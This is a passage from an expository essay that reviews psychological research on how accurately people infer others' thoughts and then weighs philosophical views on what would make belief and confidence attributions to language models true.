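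The method also leaves out the attributions that Westra considers safest. Targets report what was on their mind, which is usually personal and short-lived, and not the many beliefs that the couple share, such as what day it was. Each partner could presumably have attributed those shared beliefs to the other correctly. So a 20% score is consistent with Westra's claim that projection works for the vast majority of everyday beliefs. It counts more directly against the idea that knowing someone well makes their passing thoughts easy to read, although without a comparison group of strangers watching the same videos, we can't tell how much the 12 years helped.

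Other researchers use the term "empathic accuracy" for a simpler method. While watching the video, the target continuously moves a slider to show how positive or negative they felt, and the perceiver uses a slider to rate how the target felt. Researchers then correlate the two sets of ratings. This method needs no judges, but it only measures whether the perceiver noticed when the target's mood rose or fell. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, mention one study that gave the same people both tests and found no correlation between their scores. It is therefore worth checking which method each study used before comparing their results.

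### What helps people guess better

Words seem to matter more than body language, the focus of popular advice about reading people. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes experiments in which perceivers received only part of a recording. People who heard the sound without the picture did about as well as people who had both, while those who saw the picture with the words muffled did significantly worse. In a 2007 study by Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast, people who had only a typed transcript did worse than those who heard the voices, but better than those who had only the silent video. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to understand a chatbot through text, provided its words are connected to its states in roughly the way a person's are.

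Hodges and Kezer wanted to measure how much perceivers use the words they hear. They filmed nine men who had grown up in the Middle East answering questions about themselves and their opinions, and had each man report his thoughts in the usual way. Then 326 White American students each watched clips of four of the men and guessed what they had been thinking. One team of judges scored accuracy, this time from 0 to 3, and another rated how closely each guess matched what the man had been saying aloud. Students whose guesses stayed closer to the man's words were more accurate. This link was stronger when the man had been saying what he was thinking, but it held even when his words and thoughts differed.

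Overall, the students did badly, averaging 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is lower than in earlier studies. One reason might be that people often don't say what they are thinking. On a scale from 0 to 3, the men's reported thoughts averaged only 0.73 for similarity to their words. For example, when one man told the interviewer that he didn't like to describe himself, he was thinking about a recent idea of his, "don't follow yourself", which a stranger probably couldn't have guessed.

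The same experiment tested whether stereotypes help. In 2012 Karyn Lewis and colleagues had asked perceivers to guess the thoughts of women who had recently had their first child. Perceivers who made more stereotypical guesses, for instance that a woman was short of sleep or loved her baby, were more accurate. Westra cites this result to support his view of stereotypes, but cautiously, because he doubts the criterion. Hodges and Kezer expected the opposite result with Middle Eastern men, since American stereotypes of them are often hostile and wrong. They preregistered this prediction, but more stereotypical guesses were again more accurate.

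This doesn't show that hostile stereotypes are true. To find out which stereotypes students had in mind, Hodges and Kezer had asked 60 others what a typical Middle Eastern man would think in response to each interview question. Some answers were negative, for example about attitudes to women, but many were neutral or even flattering, such as that he would enjoy spicy food or describe himself as kind. "Terrorist" never emerged as a theme, though the students may have been hiding their worst assumptions, or the questions may not have brought them to mind. The experiment shows that fairly mild generalisations helped somewhat with a group of university students talking about themselves. We can't infer from it what happens when the stereotype is vicious and false, which is the case that worried Spaulding.

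Another common piece of advice is to imagine oneself in the other person's position. In 2018 Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments on whether this makes people more accurate, with tasks ranging from spotting fake smiles to predicting a spouse's preferences. People told to take the other person's perspective relied less on their own opinions, but they were no more accurate overall. This fits Hoch's finding that people often do worse when they discount their own attitudes, because they have nothing better to replace them with. In the final experiment, talking to the other person did help, though most people expected imagining to work as well.

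If new information is what helps, people should improve when they learn that they were wrong. Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025), in *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, tested this with answers from an opinion survey of 703 Americans. Participants saw how one respondent had answered one statement, for example that he strongly disagreed that his own gender was superior, and then predicted his answer to a related statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Only the exact answer counted as correct, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

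Before any feedback, participants in the first experiment were right about 44% of the time when guessing about respondents who agreed with them on the opening statement (Payne and colleagues call these the in-group) and 38% of the time for those who disagreed (the out-group). Their confidence was nearly the same for both groups, at 73 and 71 out of 100. It correlated only weakly with accuracy, especially for the out-group, where the correlation was about 0.16. Spaulding would expect this pattern, though the gap in accuracy is small.

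The two kinds of feedback had different effects:

- In the first experiment, with 142 participants, half of them learned the correct answers to eight of their wrong guesses. They became less confident about other respondents, but no more accurate.
- In the second experiment, 90 participants learned whether each of their guesses was right or wrong, without being told the answer, and could revise it. Accuracy rose for both groups, and confidence became a much better guide to it.

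The second result needs some care, because anyone who learns that an answer is wrong can improve by picking another at random. Payne and colleagues allow for this. If someone was right 45% of the time at first, and chose randomly among the four remaining answers for the other 55%, they would end up with

$$0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.25 = 0.5875$$

or about 59%. Participants did significantly better than that. But the four remaining answers aren't equally likely. Someone who guessed "slightly agree" and learns that this is wrong would do well to try "strongly agree" next, without any further insight into the respondent. Payne and colleagues also removed the 13% of trials on which participants kept an answer after learning that it was wrong, on the grounds that they can't have been paying attention. This makes the final scores look better. And since participants revised answers to the same questions,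 the experiment doesn't show that they would have predicted the respondent's other opinions any better.

### If the target's own report is wrong

Ickes's method treats the target's report as the truth, which Westra considers a serious weakness. There is a lot of evidence that people confabulate, meaning they sincerely give explanations of their own thoughts and choices that they made up after the fact. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), for example, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it. Similarly, a target who watches a video of an argument might work out what they must have been thinking and report it as a memory.

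Westra adds that some philosophers think people always know their own thoughts this way. On Peter Carruthers's theory, introspection is mindreading applied to oneself. If he is right, Ickes's method checks one person's mindreading against another's and assumes that the second person's is accurate. The method also covers only attributions that people can put into words. Many theorists believe that most mindreading is unconscious, so people could make many accurate attributions that they would never think to write down.

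Confabulation could push the scores in either direction. If targets' reports are wrong in haphazard ways, good perceivers will lose points they deserve, and people are better at mindreading than the scores suggest. But a target and a perceiver who watch the same video may both fall back on what anyone would think in that situation. They would then agree even if the target had been thinking about something else, and the score would be too high. So the objection doesn't favour either optimists or pessimists about mindreading, and we can't simply adjust the scores to allow for it.

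The objection is weaker for some states than others. Remembering a passing thought from ten minutes ago is difficult, and a target has no way to check the answer. Reporting an opinion on abortion is easier, because the target still holds it when asked. Payne and colleagues treat survey answers as respondents' actual attitudes, which seems reasonable for most people most of the time, although respondents can misrepresent themselves or answer carelessly.

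Westra considers decoding thoughts from brain scans as an alternative, but says this would require large advances in technology. He thinks self-reports, despite their faults, are probably the best criterion available until then. Spaulding accepts his criticism of the existing tests but is more hopeful about new ones. She proposes combining several measures that have different weaknesses.

One is agreement between observers. Researchers would show many people the same natural interaction and see whether they attribute the same states to the people in it. Agreement isn't accuracy, because observers who share a stereotype will make the same mistake. Spaulding therefore wants observers from different backgrounds, with different stereotypes and loyalties. Some arithmetic shows why this helps. Suppose that each observer has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that their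 errors are independent. If five of them agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} \approx 0.88$$

If all five observers rely on the same stereotype, they count as only one observer, and their chance of being right is still 60%. Independence doesn't help if most people are wrong. If each observer has a 40% chance of being right, five independent observers who agree will be right only 12% of the time. So we can't tell how strongly agreement indicates accuracy until we know whether people usually do better than chance on that kind of question, which is part of what we were trying to find out.

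Spaulding would also check predictions of behaviour. Observers would say what the target will do next, or better, how the target will treat *them*, since predicting someone from the sidelines differs from dealing with them. An advantage of predictions is that nobody needs to introspect to score them. But they can be right for the wrong reason when the situation leaves the target little choice. Anyone can predict that a driver will stop at a red light, whether they think the driver is considerate, is afraid of the police, or is hoping to check a message. For many purposes, a wrong attribution of this kind would be harmless. Zaki and Ochsner (2011), in *Reintegrating the Study of Accuracy Into Social Cognition Research*, describe a "pragmatic" approach to accuracy, which only requires predicting people in the situations where one deals with them. For example, John's students need to know how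 strictly he grades, but not how much he loves banjo music. A wrong attribution does harm when the situation changes and the predictions based on it become wrong too.

Finally, Spaulding suggests having actors perform a realistic scene while observers infer the characters' mental states. The actors know what they are portraying, so no one has to remember anything. As in the Sally story, the experimenters settle the right answer in advance, and the method has a similar drawback. Zaki and Ochsner note that people easily recognise posed expressions of basic emotions, but that such expressions rarely occur in real life, where even strong feelings often produce faint and ambiguous signs. Because an actor's job is to make a character understandable to an audience, observers might read actors much more accurately than they read their own colleagues.

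Spaulding expects a combination of measures to be more convincing than any one alone. If diverse observers agree about a person and also predict what that person will do, they have plausibly understood the person. She would run these tests in conditions that she thinks cause errors, such as when observers are distracted or have something to gain. Good performance there would be a strong reason to think that people are good mindreaders in general, while poor performance would be weaker evidence against it because it could reflect only the difficult conditions.

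Researchers would still have to decide what counts as good performance. Spaulding says that mindreading will look much better compared with chance than with perfection. Partly for this reason, researchers describe people's accuracy in very different terms. Zaki and Ochsner call people "consummate experts" at inferring mental states, while Hodges and Kezer say that people have some rudimentary ability, better than chance but not very accurate. A score of 20% could support either description, depending on whether it is compared with blind guessing or with reading a transcript of the other person's thoughts.

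### High scores for the wrong reason

Even with a perfect criterion, a perceiver can score well without having learned anything about the person they are judging. Accuracy research had run into this problem long before Ickes. According to Zaki and Ochsner, psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century put great effort into finding "good judges" of other people, who might be suited to jobs such as therapist. A review published in 1955 covered more than 50 such studies. A few months later, Lee Cronbach argued that their scores combined several different things. For instance, someone who knew how extraverted people are on average could assign that value to strangers and still look like a fairly good judge.

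Cronbach's solution was to divide the score into parts. Suppose a perceiver rates several people on several questions. Let $d_{ij}$ be the error for person $i$ on question $j$, meaning the perceiver's rating minus the true value. Let $\bar d$ be the average of all the errors, $\bar d_i$ the average for one person, and $\bar d_j$ the average for one question. Then the average squared error is exactly the sum of four parts:

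$$\overline{d_{ij}^{\,2}} = \bar d^{\,2} + \overline{(\bar d_i - \bar d)^2} + \overline{(\bar d_j - \bar d)^2} + \overline{(d_{ij} - \bar d_i - \bar d_j + \bar d)^2}$$

Cronbach divided accuracy into elevation, differential elevation, stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy. Elevation is whether the perceiver's ratings are too high or too low overall. Differential elevation is whether the perceiver knows which people have higher ratings in general. Stereotype accuracy is whether they know which questions get higher ratings from people in general. Differential accuracy is whether they know how a particular person differs from others on a particular question, which is closest to what we usually mean by understanding someone.

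Accuracy on the first three parts can hide a failure on the last. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 7, Anna's enjoyment of parties is 6 and her enjoyment of paperwork is 2, while Ben's are both 4. A perceiver who has met neither of them assumes that most people prefer parties to paperwork, and gives both of them a 5 for parties and a 3 for paperwork. Every rating is within one point of the truth, and the correlation between the ratings and the true values is 0.71. Yet the perceiver has given Anna and Ben identical ratings. The first three parts of the error are zero, and all of the error comes from differential accuracy.

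The results on stereotypes have the same problem. A perceiver who guesses that every new mother is tired will often be right, but is doing the same thing as a perceiver who gives Anna and Ben the same ratings. The problem also affects the survey experiment. Payne and colleagues chose respondents who had given the most common answers to their pair of statements, so that the criterion wouldn't be idiosyncratic. A participant who knew what most Americans think could therefore have done very well while paying little attention to the respondent. That knowledge is useful, but we can't tell how much of a 44% score came from knowing about Americans in general and how much came from insight into the particular respondent.

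Zaki and Ochsner believe that Cronbach meant to improve accuracy research, not end it. But most psychologists left the subject for more than 25 years and instead studied how people form impressions, without asking whether the impressions were right. This is probably one reason Spaulding and Westra had so little evidence to argue about.

Later researchers returned to the idea of separating the sources of a judgement. In 2011 Tessa West and David Kenny published the truth and bias model, which treats a judgement as the result of several pulls at once. It can be written as

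$$J - \bar T = m + t\,(T - \bar T) + b\,(B - \bar B) + e$$

Here $J$ is the perceiver's judgement, $T$ is the truth, and $B$ is the bias, meaning something else that might influence the judgement, such as the perceiver's own answer to the same question. A bar marks an average over all cases, and $e$ is the remaining error. Researchers estimate $m$, $t$ and $b$ from the data. The value of $m$ shows whether judgements are too high or too low on average, $t$ shows how strongly they follow the truth, and $b$ shows how strongly they follow the bias.

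Suppose that people estimate how satisfied their partners are with their jobs, and that $B$ is their own job satisfaction. Let $t$ be 0.2 and $b$ be 0.6, so that they are mostly projecting. Suppose also that partners tend to be similar, with a correlation of 0.5 between their satisfaction scores, and that both sets of scores are equally spread out. Someone who ignored $B$ and simply compared the judgements with the truth would find that they rise by

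$$t + b \times 0.5 = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$$

for each one-point rise in the partner's real satisfaction. This looks like moderate accuracy, but most of it comes from projection onto people who happen to be similar.

How people achieve accuracy doesn't matter for an error rate, as Westra could reply, but it does matter for predicting how the same people will do with someone else. If they projected in the same way onto strangers whose satisfaction was unrelated to their own, the figure would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. If the strangers' satisfaction correlated with their own at −0.5, the figure would be −0.1, and their guesses would tend slightly in the wrong direction. A high score with friends and spouses is therefore a poor guide to how someone will do with an unfamiliar kind of target.

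The model can separate only the influences that researchers measure. Payne and colleagues asked participants for their own view on the opening statement, but not on the statement whose answer they were predicting, so projection could explain some or all of the six-point gap between in-group and out-group. The model also takes $T$ as given, so it can't correct for a target who confabulates. It is hard to apply to the free descriptions that Ickes collects because it requires numbers, and a thought such as "he always brings up my mother" has no obvious place on a scale.

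### What nobody has measured yet

Apperly and colleagues think that the search for a better accuracy score is partly misguided. A mindreader sees only a few of a person's actions, which always fit many different beliefs. For example, Maxi might believe that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. People are also not fully rational, so a mindreader has to decide which of their inconsistent choices reflect what they really want and which are mistakes. Evidence and logic alone can't settle these questions. They conclude that skilled mindreaders rely on assumptions they share with those around them, and that a good attribution is one that a group of people, including the target, would accept after enough discussion. They compare it to choosing a present for a colleague, which requires thinking about both what the recipient would like and what everyone would find appropriate.

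This seems right about how people choose between attributions when the evidence is insufficient, but it is less convincing as a reason to give up accuracy as the standard. A guess can be correct even if the guesser couldn't have proved it, and researchers who score the guess may have information the guesser lacked. Groups can also agree about someone and be wrong. Apperly and colleagues acknowledge that a group's conclusion may not hold for a target from a different background. They also say their account concerns what people do in practice and leaves open what makes an attribution true.

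Their approach has led to an unusual test, in which each story's writer decides the right interpretation. Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with young adults from varied backgrounds, who wrote the stories about social situations that mattered to them. In a sample of 2,612 adolescents and adults, performance on the nine test items reflected a single underlying ability, and the test worked fairly across genders, ethnic groups and levels of income and education. People did better on stories by writers similar to them, as both Spaulding and Westra would predict. But similarity mattered least for the best performers, which suggests that they were doing something other than projecting.

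Apperly and colleagues say that after forty years of research, psychologists still can't explain how people arrive at any particular attribution, or why some are better at it than others. Existing tests record a person's final answer. They don't separately measure which possibilities came to mind and how the person chose between them, so a low score could mean that the person never thought of the right answer or that they rejected it. In an experiment on ambiguous pictures of social scenes, the most popular interpretation changed when participants read one sentence of background, and older and younger adults preferred different interpretations. A test that accepts only one answer would count some of these participants as poor mindreaders.

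There is also little evidence on how well people read those who differ greatly from them. People from one culture wrote all of Lee's stories. Apperly and colleagues propose writing new stories with people from a second culture and testing each group on both sets. They suggest doing the same with autistic people. This would help show whether autistic people misread others in general or mainly misread non-autistic people, who may misread them just as badly.

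## What would make an attribution to a language model true

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that the budget meeting is on Tuesday. Later in the conversation, she asks it to write a reminder to her team, and the reminder ends "see you on Tuesday". A colleague reads it and says the model believes the meeting is on Tuesday. The meeting has moved to Thursday, but the colleague could still be right, because beliefs can be false.

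When psychologists score guesses about what people are thinking, they worry that the person may misreport a thought, but they rarely doubt that there was a thought to report. With a language model, a researcher could know every word it will write and every number inside the network and still not know whether to score an attribution as correct. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts, if any, would make the attribution true. The same set of attributions could score 90% or zero, depending on which answer the experimenter picks.

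### Something inside the model

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with a content and a causal role. On this view, the colleague is right only if something inside the system has the content "the meeting is on Tuesday" and helps to produce its behavior in the way a belief would. Software agents built on language models often keep written notes that they read back later, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats a sentence in those notes as the best candidate for a belief. An assistant without notes has only its activations, the temporary patterns of numbers that the network computes as it processes the conversation.

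Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that activations do represent the world. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and claim that language models meet all of them. In the meeting example, the activations would have to carry information about the day, and this information would have to affect the reminder. The model would have to reason with it in familiar ways, such as by concluding that the slides must be ready by Monday. The model's internal arrangement of the days would have to mirror their real order. And this capacity would have to come from a selection process, which they think training provides.

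Their main case study is a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activations carried information about the board.

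A wall calendar carries information too, but it doesn't believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act. If the assistant writes "Tuesday" in the reminder and then suggests a dentist's appointment for the hour of the meeting, it has the information somewhere, but the information doesn't guide its actions consistently, as a belief would. Goldstein and Levinstein find their case incomplete on this requirement, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. A model's behaviour in games suggests that they are, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider the data decisive.

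Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model can settle such questions. They worry that a probe trained to detect what a model takes to be true might instead detect something that usually goes along with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. They also raise the difference between belief and acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one thinks it is true, as a lawyer might accept a client's story while planning the defence. The assistant might accept what the user said about Tuesday, without believing it, because a request for a reminder doesn't call for an argument. Belief and acceptance would both shape the reminder and keep the assistant's plans roughly consistent, so a probe could easily fail to tell them apart.

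Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. An experimenter could give the assistant new evidence, such as an email that moves the meeting, or raise the stakes by asking it to pay for a non-refundable room. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on models' minds should start from behaviour, observed across many kinds of prompt, tool and conversation. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover that flight exists by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

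This argument is about how to find beliefs, and a representationalist can accept most of it. On that view too, a belief has to guide action, and researchers can vary the stakes while running a probe. But the argument does mean that reading "Tuesday" out of the activations wouldn't by itself prove the colleague right. Friedman and Duede also suggest that researchers can answer many pressing questions about models without deciding whether they have mental states. That may be sensible for deciding when to trust a model, but it doesn't help anyone score the colleague's remark.

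### Whatever predicts the behaviour best

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) define interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour sufficiently well. Suppose a colleague says an assistant believes the meeting is on Tuesday, and this predicts which day the assistant will put in the reminder, book the room for and give when asked. There is then no further fact that the colleague could have got wrong. On this view, predictive success is most of what makes an attribution accurate, not just evidence that it is.

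Not every kind of predictive success is enough, though. An automatic reply that always contains the word "Tuesday" is perfectly predictable, but it has no beliefs. Bryan Wilder, a machine-learning researcher, writes in a blog post that the predictions have to come from treating the system as at least somewhat rational, with the beliefs it ought to have given its information. Without this requirement, one can make any behaviour look reasonable by inventing strange enough motives. For example, the reminder also fits the theory that the assistant believes the meeting is on Thursday and wants the whole team to turn up two days early. Goldstein and Lederman exclude such theories by looking for coherent and relatively simple sets of beliefs and desires.

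Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, denied that making truth depend on prediction reduces it to usefulness. As *Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains, he thought attributions succeed because they pick out real patterns, which someone who ignored beliefs and desires would miss.

For interpretationists, a true attribution has to predict well, but the person who makes it may not. The colleague may attribute the right belief about Tuesday but also think that the assistant wants above all to please the boss, who prefers Thursdays, and so expect the wrong reply. Conversely, somebody who thinks that the assistant puts "Tuesday" in every message will predict this reply correctly. Interpretationists can call that person wrong too, because the same assumption will give a wrong prediction as soon as the user mentions a different meeting.

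The two views could conflict over a machine that behaves exactly like the assistant but works from a gigantic list of prepared replies. Most representationalists would deny that it has beliefs, while a simple version of interpretationism implies that it does. No such list could cover all the conversations people have, so this case probably matters little in practice. A more realistic conflict arises if the assistant reads the email about Thursday but keeps writing "Tuesday" because the user insists. A representationalist might find that its activations still represent Thursday as the day, and conclude that it is humouring her. An interpretationist would look at what else it does, such as which day it chooses when it books the room without consulting her. Given enough varied behaviour, the two views would probably seldom conflict.

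In the abstract for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". His terms let people use the method without taking a side. A quasi-belief is what interpreting a system's behaviour reveals, whether or not it is a real belief. Someone who thinks no machine believes anything can still agree that the assistant quasi-believes the meeting is on Tuesday.

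### Make-believe and literal falsehood

Other philosophers think that such talk is literally false but often harmless. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) defends a view of this kind about what chatbots write. Leading theories of meaning variously require a speaker to have communicative intentions, to follow social conventions, or to have the right causal links to the things the words refer to. Mallory assumes that existing chatbots don't meet these requirements and concludes that their outputs are literally meaningless. He argues that users treat the outputs as meaningful in a game of make-believe, as children treat a doll as a baby.

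Mallory uses a famous story to question the usual alternative, that users are deluded. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded. Mallory replies that if she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death and would rather not be watched.

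People can learn facts from make-believe. On Mallory's account, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, but a listener can still learn from it when to be at the cinema. A make-believe attribution can also be wrong by the standards of the game. Sherlock Holmes lives near Regent's Park in the stories because the real Baker Street is there, so a reader who imagines him living by the sea is mistaken. Mallory's thesis is about the meaning of chatbots' words, and he leaves open whether networks contain representations. If we extend it to beliefs, the colleague's remark is correct within the game, because players are meant to imagine, from the assistant's messages, someone who thinks the meeting is on Tuesday.

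Whether a model's outputs have meaning doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that models lack the intentions that meaning requires, but a system could lack communicative intentions and still keep track of a date. Meaning also might not depend on the system's mind. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends the idea that even newly generated text can inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. The paper does, however, treat cases of models referring to new things as a problem for the wider view that models only transmit what people have written.

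Murray Shanahan gives a more direct reason to call the colleague's remark false. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argued that a simple question-answering system doesn't, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do. For instance, it can't go and look to see whether something is true. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he clarified that he was urging caution about language rather than taking a metaphysical position, and that less caution is needed as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies. An assistant that can open the calendar, find the meeting on Thursday and correct the reminder is already quite different from the system he first described.

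Shevlin sorts positions like these into three frameworks by asking whether models have mental states and whether it is appropriate for users to attribute them. On the "mindless machines" view, the answer to both is no. On the "mere roleplayers" view, which is close to Mallory's, attributions are false but useful. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, some limited attributions of belief and desire may be true.

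He rejects a popular argument for the first view, that a model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word, though he doesn't claim to refute the view itself. Any complex information-processing system can be described at several levels. For example, explaining how neurons in the skin and brain register temperature doesn't show that nobody ever thinks a room is cold.

Against the second view, he points out that when an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own intentions explain why the character sounds angry. If nothing in the model has beliefs or goals, it's unclear why treating it as a character predicts its behaviour so well. Mallory partly answers this by saying that a chatbot's apparent competence depends on the underlying model and its training data, much as Holmes's intelligence depends on Conan Doyle's. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, whose text wandered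 between voices, but less so for current assistants, which take in new information and act on it consistently. When an assistant sets a reminder for a date given in the user's first message, something in the assistant has to carry that date forward. The fictionalist can accept this and still refuse to call it a belief, but then the dispute is partly about what should count as a belief.

On the third view, belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other states. The assistant's state about the Tuesday meeting might do fairly well on both, but it has no emotional weight and may vanish when the conversation ends. An attribution's accuracy would then also come in degrees, and "it believes the meeting is on Tuesday" might be more accurate than "it is convinced".

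### Attributing a degree of confidence

Researchers often make more specific attributions, such as that a model is 75% confident that the meeting is on Tuesday. Keeling and Street (2024) make three claims about this practice in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

The first is that researchers mean it literally. They attribute confidence about films and logic, not just about which word comes next, so they are not simply using shorthand for the probabilities a model gives to the next token. They also want more than useful numbers. Many say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and explicitly distinguish this from imitating someone whose confidence is well judged.

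The second claim is that models plausibly have such states, but nobody has shown that they do. Probes can predict better than chance whether a model is processing a true or a false statement. But they could also do this if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

The third claim is that the usual techniques may fail to track a model's confidence even if it has some. Researchers can ask the model for a number, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability of "Yes" directly from the network. Keeling and Street object that a reported number is partly a matter of chance, like any text the model produces. Counting many answers reduces this problem but introduces another. The network gives each possible token $k$ a score $x_k$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

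$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting the user can choose. Suppose "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are the only possible answers and "Tuesday" has a probability of 75% at $T = 1$. Its probability is 90% at $T = 0.5$ and 63% at $T = 2$, although nothing in the network has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using $T = 1$, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens. Even then, they see no positive reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches the model's confidence in it.

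Reading a model's confidence in a claim directly from its probabilities is also difficult, because the probabilities apply to words. Suppose a model is asked "Is the meeting on Tuesday?" and assigns 60% to "Yes", 10% to other ways of agreeing, 10% to all ways of disagreeing, 15% to "probably" and 5% to irrelevant words. Its confidence is 60% if we count only "Yes", 70% if we count all agreement, and 87.5% if we divide agreement by agreement plus disagreement. None of these methods handles "probably" well, and rewording the question can change all three results.

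The point about chance seems weaker than the rest. People also give slightly different numbers on different days, and averaging helps with both people and models. The lack of any established link between the numbers and the state is more serious, especially for someone who thinks confidence is a hidden state that causes the answers. On a rival view, common in economics, an agent's confidence is whatever makes best sense of its choices. Keeling and Street deny that researchers had this view in mind, since the researchers weren't offering choices as evidence. More recent work comes closer to it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), for example, tests how well an inferred belief predicts a model's outputs.

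### Whose belief it is

"The model believes the meeting is on Tuesday" also doesn't specify what "the model" refers to. While the assistant writes its reminder, the same network may be telling another user that her meeting is on Friday, and telling a third that it knows of no meeting. If "the model" meant the network, the network would hold all these views at once. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects the idea that the network is what holds the beliefs, partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently across conversations. Goldstein and Lederman agree that beliefs and desires don't adequately predict the network's behaviour.

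The hardware is also a poor candidate for what holds the beliefs, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can serve several conversations at once. Many philosophers therefore favor the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some products switch between models partway through a conversation. If a faster model handles the user's first message and a slower one writes the reminder, there are two virtual instances, and the one that writes "Tuesday" never received the original message directly. Chalmers prefers to attribute beliefs to the thread, which is the series of instances that handle the conversation in turn.

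Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance by pointing out that the network, as it processes each token, stores lists of numbers that it can retrieve when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, the prediction made at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They are responding to Jonathan Birch, who argues that little more than the transcript connects one step to the next, and that the lasting conversational partner is therefore an illusion. Birch could reply that the stored numbers add nothing new, because the transcript and the network together determine them. But when the assistant writes the reminder, it still draws on what it computed when the user named the day, which is the kind of connection a representationalist would look for.

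Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views that involve personas, the characters a model plays. One ties the mind to a persona within a single instance, and the other ties it to a persona of the model more generally. Personas matter because a character can assert something that the system playing it represents as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing characters with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle, who held that the Sun goes round the Earth. Prompting a model to play a character changed what it said but made little difference to its internal representation of what is true. Some kinds of further training did change that representation, in one case by a large amount. So if a user shows an assistant the correct date of a meeting and asks it to play a secretary who wrongly thinks the meeting is on Tuesday,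 "it believes the meeting is on Tuesday" could be true of the secretary but false of the system playing her.

The best unit may depend on the attribution. A belief about this week's meeting belongs most naturally to one conversation, while "It wants to be helpful" describes a character that appears in millions of them. An experimenter has to say which unit a question is about, or participants who have a different unit in mind will be marked wrong for answering a different question. This doesn't require a general theory of machine identity.

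### What counts as an error

The table applies each view to the colleague's remark.

| View | The remark is an error if | What an experiment on predicting behaviour measures |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | No internal state with that content guides the assistant's behaviour as a belief would | Indirect evidence of accuracy |
| Interpretationism | Attributing the belief doesn't help to predict the assistant well, or a rival interpretation does better | Accuracy, fairly directly |
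| Quasi-beliefs | The same, though the remark claims only a quasi-belief | Accuracy about quasi-beliefs, fairly directly |
| Fictionalism | It doesn't fit the make-believe, or the speaker mistakes the make-believe for fact | Skill at the make-believe |
| All such attributions are literally false | The speaker means it literally | Usefulness, but not accuracy |

Shevlin's minimal agents don't have their own row because he does not settle what makes the limited attributions true. An interpretationist and a representationalist could both adopt his third framework and still score the colleague differently.

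Even for an interpretationist, a correct prediction shows little when rival attributions predict the same thing, as with the driver at the red light. A participant who thinks the assistant believes the meeting is on Tuesday and one who thinks it is humouring the user will make different predictions only in cases like the room booking, so the experiment has to include such cases. The experimenter also has to ask participants what they think the assistant believes and wants, because someone who has only noticed that it tends to repeat the user's words might predict the reminder just as well without attributing any belief to it.

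## Measuring a language model's beliefs and preferences

To score the beliefs and desires people attribute to a language model, an experimenter needs a separate measure of the model's beliefs and desires to compare them with. This measure could come from the model's behavior across many tasks, its choices between outcomes, its activations, or its statements about itself. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly for other purposes.

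Models are easier to study than people in one respect. Someone who has just answered a question remembers it and may try to be consistent the next time. A model usually starts every conversation in the same state, so an experimenter can ask it sixteen versions of a question in separate conversations without any answer influencing the others.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In one of Smolin and Wilder's tasks, a model reads a patient's age, medical history and habits, and estimates the probability that the patient has chronic kidney disease. In separate conversations, it decides whether the same patient should be screened and whether to accept a bet that the patient has the disease. If the model has a degree of belief that the patient has the disease, that belief should affect all three answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore test whether a single number per patient is enough to predict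 them.

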